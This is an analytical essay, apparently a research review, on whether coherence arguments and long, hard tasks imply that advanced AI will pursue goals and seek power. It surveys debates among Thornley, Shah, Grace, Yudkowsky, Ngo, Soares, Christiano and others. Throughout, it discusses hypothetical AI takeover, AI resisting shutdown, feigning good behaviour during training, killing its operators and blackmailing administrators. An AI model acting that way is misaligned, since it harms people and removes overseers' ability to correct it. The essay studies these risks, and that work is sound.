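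His main case turns this into a possible money pump. Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A+ and knows it can swap A+ for B and then B for A. It may make the first swap because it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and the second because it doesn't prefer B to A. It would then have A, although it could have kept A+, which it prefers.

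However, the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. It can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has traded A+ for B, it will refuse A and keep B. By its own standards it has lost nothing, because it does not consider B worse than A+.

Thornley shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gave up X to choose between Y and Z. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by ruling out Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving it with Z, which is worse than Y. But then both options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. When an agent loses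 out because it did not know about a later offer, Thornley blames its ignorance and not its preferences.

This could matter for safety. An AI might prefer a larger research budget to a smaller one but have a preferential gap between finishing the research itself and being switched off while someone else finishes it. Thornley's policy would protect the AI from money pumps without requiring it to close that gap. The AI would then have less reason to spend any of the budget on keeping itself running.

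### The search for a better theorem

Some readers thought that the result Thornley wanted followed trivially from the complete class theorem. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* tries to settle the matter by making the claim precise and looking for a counterexample. It describes a single-player game that can go on for ever. A hidden state, such as the result of every future roll of the dice, contains everything the player is unsure about. The player alternately gets information and acts, and the outcome depends on the hidden state and the player's actions. Some outcomes are better than others, but the player may be unable to compare some pairs. The conjecture is that in every such game, any strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated.

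The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. The player can either pick a number or refuse to play. If she picks the hidden number, something bad happens, and if she picks any other, she wins a prize. Refusing is not dominated, because any number she picks could be the hidden one, in which case she would have done better to refuse.

But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility either, whatever the player's probabilities and utilities. Let a be how much better winning is for her than refusing, and b how much better refusing is than losing. If she thinks that n is the hidden number with probability p(n), then picking n instead of refusing changes her expected utility by

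(1 − p(n)) × a − p(n) × b.

This is positive whenever p(n) is less than a / (a + b). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number has a probability below that limit. If the prize is a cookie and losing means death, and death is a million times as bad for her as the cookie is good, she needs a number with a probability below one in 1,000,001. So there is a strategy that no alternative dominates and that does not maximise any expected utility, and the conjecture is false.

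The example needs infinitely many possible hidden numbers, which limits how far it applies to real machines. *Let's look for coherence theorems* also argues that the conjecture follows from the complete class theorem for games in which only the first move matters. It leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns, which are the most like real life.

One reader objected that the test is too lenient, because someone who turns down every good bet for fear of losing it is passing up free money, even if no other strategy dominates hers. The reply was that calling a bet good already requires probabilities, which the theorem is supposed to show agents should use. Another reader suspected that in a complicated enough world, an agent with fairly simple preferences could avoid dominated strategies only by nearly maximising expected utility. This seems plausible,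 but nobody in the discussion proved it, and it would still be weaker than the original claim.

The same discussion also raised a problem for Thornley's policy. Suppose a woman turns down her first suitor and finds each later one slightly worse. Because she never accepts anything worse than what she has turned down, she refuses them all and ends up alone. If she has no preference between being single and being married, her strategy is not dominated, but it is hard to call the result a success. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* answers that the policy suits a special kind of game, in which the player always holds something she can keep until the end. Most decisions aren't like that. For example, a patient who puts off an operation cannot keep today's chances of recovery while she waits to see what else her doctors offer.

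Thornley seems right that the theorem does not exist in the form people cited, and that incomplete preferences need not lead to sure losses. It is less clear how well his policy would work for an AI that rarely knows what its next choice will be.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's objection, from 2018, would apply even if every capable agent did maximise expected utility. He points out that for any agent at all, one can write down a utility function that it maximises perfectly. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

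U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise.

For any agent, we can construct a utility function that gives the highest possible score to whatever the agent does at each step. A robot that just twitches on the floor maximises such a function, and so does a program that always chooses the option labelled "A". Neither gathers resources or resists being switched off. So an observer who knows only that something maximises expected utility can't predict anything about what it will do.

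The trick works because the theorem allows anything to count as an outcome, including whole histories of the world. In Grace's illustration, a traveller who wants to spend a few days in Paris pays to fly there and then pays again to fly home. She ends up back where she started with less money, which looks like a money pump, but she got the trip she wanted. If an agent can care about histories in this way, any apparent money pump might be a series of trades it wanted to make. Allowing only preferences about how the world is at a particular moment would block the trick, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences will be of that kind.

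He also finds it strange that anyone would expect such a theorem to show that AI is dangerous. In a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly, the axioms would require little more than that the AI's choices be transitive. Such an AI could be just as dangerous, and transitivity alone obviously doesn't explain why.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection. It proposes a view of goals similar to Dennett's, in which a system's behavior looks goal-directed when treating it as a utility maximiser is the *best* way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that repeatedly prints "it twitches again" predicts it perfectly. A program that models the whole world and works out which twitch would maximise the robot's utility function is far longer and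 predicts nothing extra.

Shah answered that he had suggested a similar idea himself, but that it proves too much if used to argue that AI is risky. Many of his relatives, he said, can best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want something, and they do not need to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Someone defending the proposal replied that it was meant to count a mouse as an agent too, and that it would be a bad definition if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this view, the more powerful the optimiser that best describes a system, the more dangerous the system is. This shifts the argument from coherence to the claim that coherence was supposed to establish, that capable AIs will pursue goals.

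### Grace's reply

In her 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Grace argues that Shah has shown less than many people think. Coherence matters if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it makes none impossible.

She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, which an observer can't always infer from its behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple are happily talking. The second are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second couple have a reason to resolve their disagreement, and when they do, their car will probably move.

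Grace applies this to an imaginary AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then agrees to pay 7 dollars for a membership with morning classes, and later accepts a dollar off in return for limiting its user to evenings. It now pays a dollar a week more than it did for the ordinary membership, and its user cannot attend the morning classes. One could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But suppose that internally it has just three preferences, for its user to have a membership, to have a better one and to have more money, and that it weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money that it would prefer its user to keep, and it has a reason to change.

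She suggests three ways this sort of pressure could work. The agent might notice the waste and correct its own preferences. Its designers, or a training process that rewards success, might correct them instead. Or more coherent agents might outcompete less coherent ones.

Shah's point is that a coherent agent could be like anything, but Grace expects an agent that makes such a correction to end up much as it was before, with less conflict. If it sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or for something unrelated like riding dolphins. Grace also expects the agent to pursue its goals more effectively. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different ideas will spend a lot of effort undoing its own work, even if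 none of them tries to sabotage the others. Becoming more coherent should therefore tend to make an agent more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Grace offers these claims as hypotheses.

Shah replied in the comments on the AI Impacts essay that he had been arguing against a different claim, that an agent must care about things because it is intelligent. If an agent already cares about things, and those things are fairly simple, he thinks the argument for maximising expected utility "goes through fine". He did not find it obvious that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, or that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

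Grace then separated two meanings of having goals. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some drive towards something at least some of the time, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She had taken coherence arguments to be about the step from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah was worried about the step from intelligence to weak goals. Shah agreed with this description, and they seem to have had little left to disagree about. Both thought that pressure towards coherence gives weakly goal-directed systems stronger goals, but neither knew how strong that pressure is.

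Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same comments that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared the idea to "health points" in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why having more of them is better. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would end up understanding less about livers. In the same way, Ngo thinks, talking about utility hides how little people know about the concepts, instincts and desires that make up a goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that a theory of health points would still greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted that it would help them choose between patients, but not that it would help them design organs. His objection therefore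 applies more to using coherence to explain how an AI works than to using it to predict roughly what an AI will do.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation at all?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks whether people can use coherence to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, they could if three claims were true: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales argues against all three.

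Thornley's argument gives reason to doubt that an AI must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, and Shah's gives reason to doubt that maximising it would make the AI predictable. The remaining claim, that AI will avoid exploitation, also needs some qualification. An agent that could lose money in a cycle of trades loses none until someone offers it those trades. For example, a shipping company's AI could have circular preferences among three routes for years without losing money if the routes were never all open in the same season.

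AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold for such a weakness to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which might be hard if it is spread across thousands of separate preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The prospect of loss must move the agent to become coherent, though it might instead conclude that losing money is good because every step on the way was good. And the agent must be able to change its own preferences. Humans often fail the first or last condition, and Grace notes in the AI Impacts essay that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. She adds that this might be a poor guide to AI, because well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took people that long.

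Competition could produce coherence even if no individual agent reformed itself. In the debate over Shah's essay, one participant imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much pretend money they end up with but love making the prices show funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that those who traded consistently would then set the prices. This seems right as long as someone in the class wants the money. It is also a reason to expect AIs to be most coherent about things that people and other AIs compete for, such as money and computing power.

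### Values that depend on the setting

Even under this sort of pressure, a system might never develop a single fixed utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, by the pseudonymous DragonGod, argues that such functions are an unnatural form for intelligence to take. A system is "strongly coherent" in this sense if its final goals never change or, more exactly, if its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod points out that no known animal is like this, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that is.

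The alternative comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed. On this view, values are influences on decisions that switch on in particular contexts and grow stronger when acting on them leads to reward. A nurse may be patient on the ward and ruthless at cards without having an underlying formula for trading patience against winning. DragonGod's main evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love probably helped human ancestors survive and have children, but people value friendship for its own sake, not as a means of spreading their genes. If selection for reproductive success produced a collection of other values, training an AI on one objective might do the same.

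Context-dependent values needn't be incoherent. Grace discusses a creature that thinks a red ball is worth fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. A trader could profit from it every week, but only as an airline profits from people who visit Paris, by selling them something they want. The creature gets the red balls it wants on Tuesdays, so it has no reason of its own to change. The pressure on an AI with such values would come from the people who use it, who may not share them. If you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for 15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money.

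Several readers of *Contra "Strong Coherence"* thought it drew too sharp a contrast. One argued that as an agent learns, its context-dependent values will gradually stop interfering with one another, at least where the agent cares a lot, so it will become more coherent and goal-directed. But it will not want to maximise one utility function everywhere, because that would mean giving up values it already has. DragonGod made a related point by asking a critic whether he would take a pill that made him maximise a single simple utility function, which most people probably wouldn't do.

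A harder objection is that agents with messy values can still build a machine without them. Humans aren't strongly coherent, but a determined group could try to build a machine that rates every plan by one fixed standard and carries out the best. An early AI might do so too. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a capable system like that, because the only known way to get a capable system is to search or train for it, and this process produces messy values. That may be true of current methods, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible. DragonGod calls the whole case "low confidence speculation", and the analogy with animals is weak evidence by itself, since nobody trained animals to carry out projects on someone else's behalf.

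### What is left of premise three

The arguments about bad trades support a conditional version of premise three. If an AI already cares about results in the world, both it and the people who train it have some reason to stop it from undermining its own efforts. These reasons should make the AI more coherent about the things it often has to trade off, without necessarily giving it a complete ranking of everything or a single goal.

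That is much less than defenders of the claim have often said, but premise four may not need more. Thornley's agent cannot choose between an egg and an album, but it prefers an egg with a dollar to an egg without one. An AI with many such gaps in its preferences could find money and computing power just as useful, provided they helped with most of the things it cared about. Turner has argued that coherent preferences and power are linked, but the preferences have to be about outcomes, since the twitching robot maximises a utility function perfectly and has no use for power.

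Coherence does not determine whether an AI will care about outcomes. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that training does. If developers grade an AI on later results, training will weed out strategies that run in circles, along with any taste for running in circles for its own sake. He thinks this also explains why animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. A critic in the same discussion accepted that this might well happen, but pointed out that it is a different argument from the one about coherence. It relies on a prediction about how companies will train AI, and it allows for an AI that cares about outcomes and also about other things, such as following instructions or keeping its word. Such an AI might be coherent enough to run a research programme for years and still turn down resources that would help.

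## Do long, hard tasks require the pursuit of goals?

The coherence arguments apply mainly to an AI that already cares about results. Other arguments are meant to explain why a capable AI would care about results at all, or at least behave as if it did. They start from the work people want done. Developing a drug, for example, takes years and runs into problems nobody foresaw, so only something that keeps returning to its goal is likely to finish. This is the claim's second premise, that reliably achieving a hard result requires steering towards it.

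### How repair changes the odds

The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any real system. Suppose a task has 100 steps. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the system catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finishing rises to

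0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

Repairing failures matters more as tasks get longer. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system that repaired nothing would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that repaired nine failures in ten would finish 37 per cent of the time, and it would have to repair 99 in 100 to finish 90 per cent of the time.

A system that made far fewer mistakes could reach the same figures without repairing anything. But much of what goes wrong in a long project is not the fault of whoever is doing it. A supplier goes bankrupt, or a trial shows that the drug damages the liver, and more care at step 12 would not have prevented it. Real failures also depend on one another. A misunderstanding at step 3 can spoil the next fifty steps, and only something that checks the whole plan will notice it.

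Only some kinds of repair amount to pursuing a goal. When a computer sends a file over the internet, its software checks that each piece has arrived and sends it again if it hasn't. Repeating a step until it passes a fixed check corrects nearly every failure here, and the software needs no information about what the file is for.

Other failures need more than that. If step 41 of a building project is to order bricks from a factory that has burned down, ordering them again achieves nothing. Someone has to know what the bricks were for, find out whether concrete blocks would do, and change the later steps to fit. A system that can do this for many kinds of failure is steering towards a finished building, so it is a consequentialist in the behavioural sense, at least while the job lasts. Long jobs involve many such failures, so the argument from difficulty seems right up to this point. The disputes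 are mostly about what other traits a system with this ability would have.

### The work and the machine that does it

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this question in typed conversations in September 2021, which Soares moderated. Ngo thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. He argued that a system that learned mainly by making predictions could lack much of what people use to pursue their goals. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do several kinds of reasoning without being much of an agent.

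Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but can't be adapted to drive blue ones with a few changes, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that solving very hard intellectual problems and taking over the world also have a lot in common, and that people who don't know what they share will underestimate how much it is. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would probably assume that anything with a mind can both see and hear.

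Hard tasks differ in how much they require the pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky conceded that a machine might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent in any worrying way, by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a deep search. It would still need something to direct that search, and human mathematicians do pursue goals, since they prove small results on the way to larger ones. He considered science more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world. A scientist also has to design experiments whose results will show which hypothesis is right, and that is already a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider built and run by people would fall somewhere in between.

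These concessions would weaken the claim about transformative AI if theorems, or analyses of existing data, could transform the world by themselves. Yudkowsky said he knew of no such route, but he was looking for a single act large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is much easier to satisfy. Ngo expected the first AIs of roughly human ability to create great wealth and a lot of useful science, which might meet Karnofsky's definition without any such act.

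Ngo also asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about its plans. He suggested that it might produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a route through time to some outcome, and that "the work you're trying to do" makes it consequentialist, regardless of what kind of system does it.

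Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that has no thoughts and emits whatever signals will lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill its builders would lead to more paperclips, its output will reflect that fact. He had come to this way of thinking through an unpublished story he wrote about a time loop that has to be self-consistent. The loop kills the people who built the time machine because they would otherwise have closed the loop too early.

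The time machine shows that harmful plans can be effective no matter what finds them. It is less useful for predicting which plans a real AI will find, because it in effect considers every possible output, while a real planner considers very few. Alexander Turner has made the related point that developers train a system to generate plans, rather than choosing from all the plans that would work, and that the training affects which plans it generates. One reply is that the facts that make harmful plans effective also shape the training, since a system will learn whatever habits of planning tend to succeed. That seems true for obstacles that come up in training, but it gives less reason to expect kinds of plans that training never rewarded.

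Ngo also imagined a planner that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that would work there. This seems different from an agent that is trying to get something in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was possible and might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and thought its plans might still harm the people who read them. He also described it as one line of code away from the dangerous version, because someone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation and carry out the plan it wrote.

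Ngo then asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designing nanomachines spent 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators, the operators would die. For them to survive, he said, the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished working out how to kill them.

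Yudkowsky offered a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" as an example of a very safe high-level planner. He said the danger in a plan comes from how hard the system has to work to find it. Ngo could accept this for extremely advanced AI, but he was asking about systems that do research somewhat beyond human ability. He thought the way those systems did the work could still make a large difference. The two never settled how far above human ability that would remain true.

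### Wanting as staying on target

By 2023 many people had noticed that language models did not seem to want very much, and some asked when the theorists who had predicted goal-directed AI would admit their mistake. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this weakness and the apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

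Soares gives the example of a blender. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if one spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, even if they had no idea how it worked. Long tasks need the same sort of persistence because obstacles keep coming up, and a system that picks a new target at each obstacle will rarely reach its original one. Soares therefore thinks that an AI that succeeded at such tasks without more of this wanting would be a contradiction, or at least "an extreme surprise".

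He admits that the point is almost a tautology. If "wanting" an outcome means bringing it about despite many obstacles, then an AI that does this wanted the outcome. Beyond this definition, he predicts that AIs will get better at overcoming obstacles in general as their tasks get longer, including some obstacles that people would prefer them to leave alone.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that an AI may come to want something other than what its developers rewarded or its user asked for. Natural selection gave humans a mixture of other desires instead of a wish to spread their genes, and training might likewise give an AI a mixture of aims that merely led to success. Soares warns that by the time anyone noticed these aims, the AI would be very good at getting around obstacles, including people trying to shut it down.

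In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, because rewarding a finished task strengthens whatever in the system helped to finish it. On easy tasks that may be a memorised answer, but on hard ones it will often include noticing a failure and looking for another way. Developers can instil this behaviour without intending to, and they may be unable to get success on hard tasks without it.

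The training argument depends on persistence carrying over from one kind of task to another. Yudkowsky had defended that step in 2021, arguing that training would find one set of general problem-solving patterns more easily than a separate solution for each of many subproblems. Natural selection rewarded humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded.

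Ngo doubted that humans were a good guide to this. The human genome passes on little knowledge, so each person has to learn nearly everything again, which favours general learning ability. Humans also evolved by surviving outdoors and competing with one another, while developers can train an AI on scientific problems alone. He suggested that an AI trained to run experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at them and still lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in training had rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small chunks of text) and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

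Ngo's forgetful scientist would be safer only for as long as its makers wanted it to be forgetful. A later review of Soares's essay points out that people who worry about AI risk are relieved that models don't try hard to complete long projects on their own, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company regret this and pay people to change it. METR, which tests AI models, has since found rapid growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

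The reviewer did not think Soares had shown that disaster would follow. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. It could be persistent in a way that never makes betraying its users look attractive. Or people could keep humans in the loop instead of building AIs that complete long projects alone. The reviewer thought each option was possible in principle but difficult in practice, and complained that the essay discussed none of them.

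### Where new ideas come from

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. An AI couldn't found companies or start new sciences by acting at random, so if it does these things for years without help, something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, where the AI learns what a skilled human would do and does that. He believes that current language models get almost all of their ability from imitation, and that this is why they aren't ruthless.

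To show the limits of imitation, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would have invented new sciences and industries. Humans did something like this when they built language, technology and the modern economy with much the same brains they had in the Stone Age, without any training data from outside.

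Byrnes argues that if the models in the box keep whatever new ideas seem right to them, their errors will build up until the whole system goes astray. So the selection of ideas has to depend on their consequences, meaning whether they turn out to work. Over the centuries, more and more of what the models know will come from this selection and less from the human writing they started with. He concludes that such a box would either need ruthless consequentialist agents at the start or would produce them along the way.

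The part about selection is persuasive, but the conclusion about agents needs more support, because a process can select by consequences even if none of its participants do. If a software company rejects every change that fails its tests, its code will get better even if each programmer only cares about finishing work on time. The sealed box also leaves out the people who now choose problems for AIs and throw away their bad answers. If people keep doing this while AIs transform the world, the process will be less like the box, although they may slow it down enough that their employers want to remove them.

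One reader doubted Byrnes's claim that language models get nearly everything from imitation, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from reward. The reader also asked why a model couldn't imitate how humans invent things. Human inventors select ideas by their consequences, but most also have social instincts that keep them from being ruthless, and a good enough imitation might copy both.

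Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone called Joe today, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He said it can't imitate well how Joe changes over that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. The reader took this as a fault in current models and saw no reason why imitation itself should fail. It is hard to say who is right, because that depends on how well future models learn while they work.

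Byrnes agrees that humans are consequentialists who mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes this to the unusual set of rewards evolution gave them, including their social instincts, and thinks nobody yet knows how to design the equivalent for an AI. So even if open-ended progress does require consequentialism, the prediction that AI will be ruthless also depends on which rewards developers will use.

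### Planning well without wanting the result

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejected Soares's argument in a comment on the essay. He thinks that if a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?", it is still unclear whether the system wants X in any sense that matters for AI risk. One could test this by asking it the same question about Y. If it plans just as well for Y, it is skilled at finding means to ends and has no attachment to X.

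Under the behavioural definition, a language model already "wants" X if it proposes good ways to get X and adapts them when something goes wrong. But its user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Christiano points out that the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants. He accuses Soares of moving between two meanings of "want". In the weak sense, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it. In the strong sense, a system that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way. The argument from long tasks is nearly true by definition if "want" has the weak sense, but it is alarming only if the word has the strong sense.

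Defenders of Soares replied by citing his earlier comment on why nobody can write out a full plan for a hard task in advance. A biologist's plan would have to cover every possible result of every experiment, and how to rethink the theory after each one. The plan is much shorter if it includes a reasoner that can respond to results as they come in. An AI that only answers questions would therefore fail, recommend running a second AI that acts in real time, or ask for new observations at every stage and return one small step that people may not understand. In the last two cases, people would have to trust whatever is doing the reasoning.

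However, asking for one step at a time may limit what an AI learns to want. Another participant imagined an AI working on a six-month project. A person reviews each hour of its work and rates how useful the actions look for the project, but nobody rewards the AI for how the project turns out. The AI might then come to want good ratings for its next hour of work, or something else short-term, while the project still moves towards its end. Large companies can work in a similar way. One critic replied that their employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. This is true, but an employee who wants to please her manager by Friday is much less worrying than one who will do anything to raise the share price over ten years.

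Under this method, reviewers will mark down good moves that they don't understand, so the AI may do worse than one that learns from final results. But learning from final results is slow when each one takes months to arrive. The participant who proposed the method left open how much worse the AI would do. If the difference is small, long tasks give developers little reason to train AIs that want long-term results, but if it is large, competition will push developers to train them.

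Christiano also asked Soares's side to name a task that AIs could not do before they started wanting things. He suspected that essays like Soares's would keep appearing even after AIs had made research ten times faster. One reply was that wanting comes in degrees and that future AIs will do more of it. On this view, the definition of "want" should leave open whether people can see and control what an AI wants. This seems a better way to set up the problem, because it keeps both Soares's link between long tasks and wanting and Christiano's point that the link does not show that anyone will lose control.

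Christiano thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is rather likely to want reward, or something that has regularly accompanied it, and that this will become more likely as models improve. But he doesn't think long tasks have much to do with it.

### Habits, personalities and goals

Dario Amodei bases his objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) on experience with real models. He thinks pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as if it were a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. The neat story here is that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex than that, with something like a range of personas. Some readers thought he was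 attacking a position nobody holds, but a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* said this was false.

Amodei's evidence is a reason to doubt that current models will behave like paperclip maximisers. It is weaker evidence against premise two, which doesn't require a system to have a single goal. The engineers who put people on the Moon had complicated personalities and many other interests, but they still found ways around thousands of obstacles.

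One critic replied to Amodei that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to be useful. The critic thought it no coincidence that current models show little interest in power and are also not very powerful. The critic added that if someone did build a powerful AI without this tendency, someone else could build a stronger one with it, probably with less effort. The critic said none of this depends on whether the latest version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has a nice personality.

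The part about a stronger rival is, as another participant pointed out, an argument about what reckless developers might do, and it doesn't show what a capable AI has to be like. As for the part about weakness, its defenders need to say beforehand which work an AI that doesn't seek power can't do. Otherwise, they can explain away any capable and well-behaved AI by saying that it isn't powerful enough yet.

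The same debate produced a more detailed alternative, which one participant called "shaped cognition". Imagine two programming agents. The first looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and it may notice that taking over the world would help. The second has learned to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It could agree that the argument for taking over the world is valid and still go back to writing code, because its training never gave it a reason to care, much as most people can hear a clever argument for abandoning their families and remain unmoved.

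Human behavior offers some support for this. Beginners in many fields work through the consequences of each option and often get them wrong, while experts tend to see at once what to do. Most people also largely copy the people around them, which is often wiser than working everything out for themselves. The participant who made this case admitted that nobody reaches the Moon that way, that real thinking mixes the two styles, and that the argument was too weak to justify the risk of building a very powerful AI.

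The critic replied that anyone who wants to know what wins should look at fierce competition with few limits on time or resources, rather than at ordinary muddling through, because people fail or settle for average results for many reasons. Yudkowsky had made a related point to Ngo in 2021, when he asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that a rule book that worked as well as the hunter-gatherer would need far too many rules. The giant look-up table has the same problem.

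Trained habits can be much richer than a rule book, because nobody has to write them down. But an agent that relies on them still has to deal with obstacles like the burned brick factory. A programming agent that finds its test server down must work out what the server was for and what else would do, so it can't avoid thinking about consequences altogether. But training may control which options it thinks about. A human programmer would look for another server, and it wouldn't occur to her to blackmail the administrator.

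Shaped cognition is therefore probably best understood as consequentialist reasoning within limits set by training. The argument that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things gives some reason to expect harder tasks to loosen those limits, since an AI that considers more options will sometimes finish when others give up. But training can also punish options that people dislike, as long as people notice them. Neither side has shown which effect will be stronger in AIs that can do transformative work.

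### A goal for each task, or one goal throughout

All of these arguments, where they succeed, are about what an AI does while it is working on something. People often go on to conclude that the AI has a lasting goal of its own. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* separates the two conclusions in reply to an essay by Gillen and Barnett. Slightly simplified, they are:

- For every task, there is some outcome that the AI pursues during that task.
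- There is some outcome that the AI pursues during every task.

The claims "on every long task, the AI pursues some goal" and "there is some goal that the AI pursues on every long task" differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but the second doesn't follow from the first. A taxi driver heads for some address on every trip and finds a way round closed roads, but he isn't trying to reach the same address each time.

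*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that capable AIs will pursue goals in the first sense, comparing them to a rat that still walks to a lever and presses it after someone has moved the rat further away. An ant with a certain parasite, by contrast, looks for food by day and climbs a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal may eat it, which benefits the parasite. The ant's behaviour may have a clear direction at any moment, but no single goal predicts what it does over the whole day.

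A very capable AI could take its goals from whatever people ask of it. Asked to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, it sets reminders and finds a sensible time for the appointment. If it is then given a scientific problem, it works on that and no longer pursues the earlier goal. The AI can therefore plan for something well in the future without having that goal all the time.

The difference matters for the story in which an AI feigns good behaviour during training, because such an AI must want something it expects to get later and keep wanting it through many unrelated tasks. An AI that takes its goals from each request has no such lasting goal, so it has no reason to pretend. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* adds that a lasting private goal would compete with doing the current task well, so training on a broad range of tasks should tend to remove it. An AI that already knew it was in training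 might protect its goal by doing every task well, but it would need to have the goal already.

Yudkowsky's question to Ngo about the planner, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans", suggests the objection that something in the AI has to stay the same from one task to the next, or it wouldn't reliably help with all of them. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts this, but says that the constant part could be a standard for choosing actions, such as doing what the user asks in a helpful and harmless way. A reader asked whether harmlessness is itself a lasting goal, which depends on what the AI has learned. An AI that wants as little harm as possible to happen anywhere has a lasting and possibly very ambitious goal about the world, while one that only avoids doing harm itself has a rule about its own conduct.

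Gillen and Barnett suggest another way for lasting goals to appear. Developers who train an AI on ambitious tasks can't control its motives precisely, so it may keep some ambition after the tasks are over. They grant that there is little reason to expect its goals to be completely stable at first. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that Gillen and Barnett never explain how the goals would become stable later. The objection is fair, but the lack of a known mechanism is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

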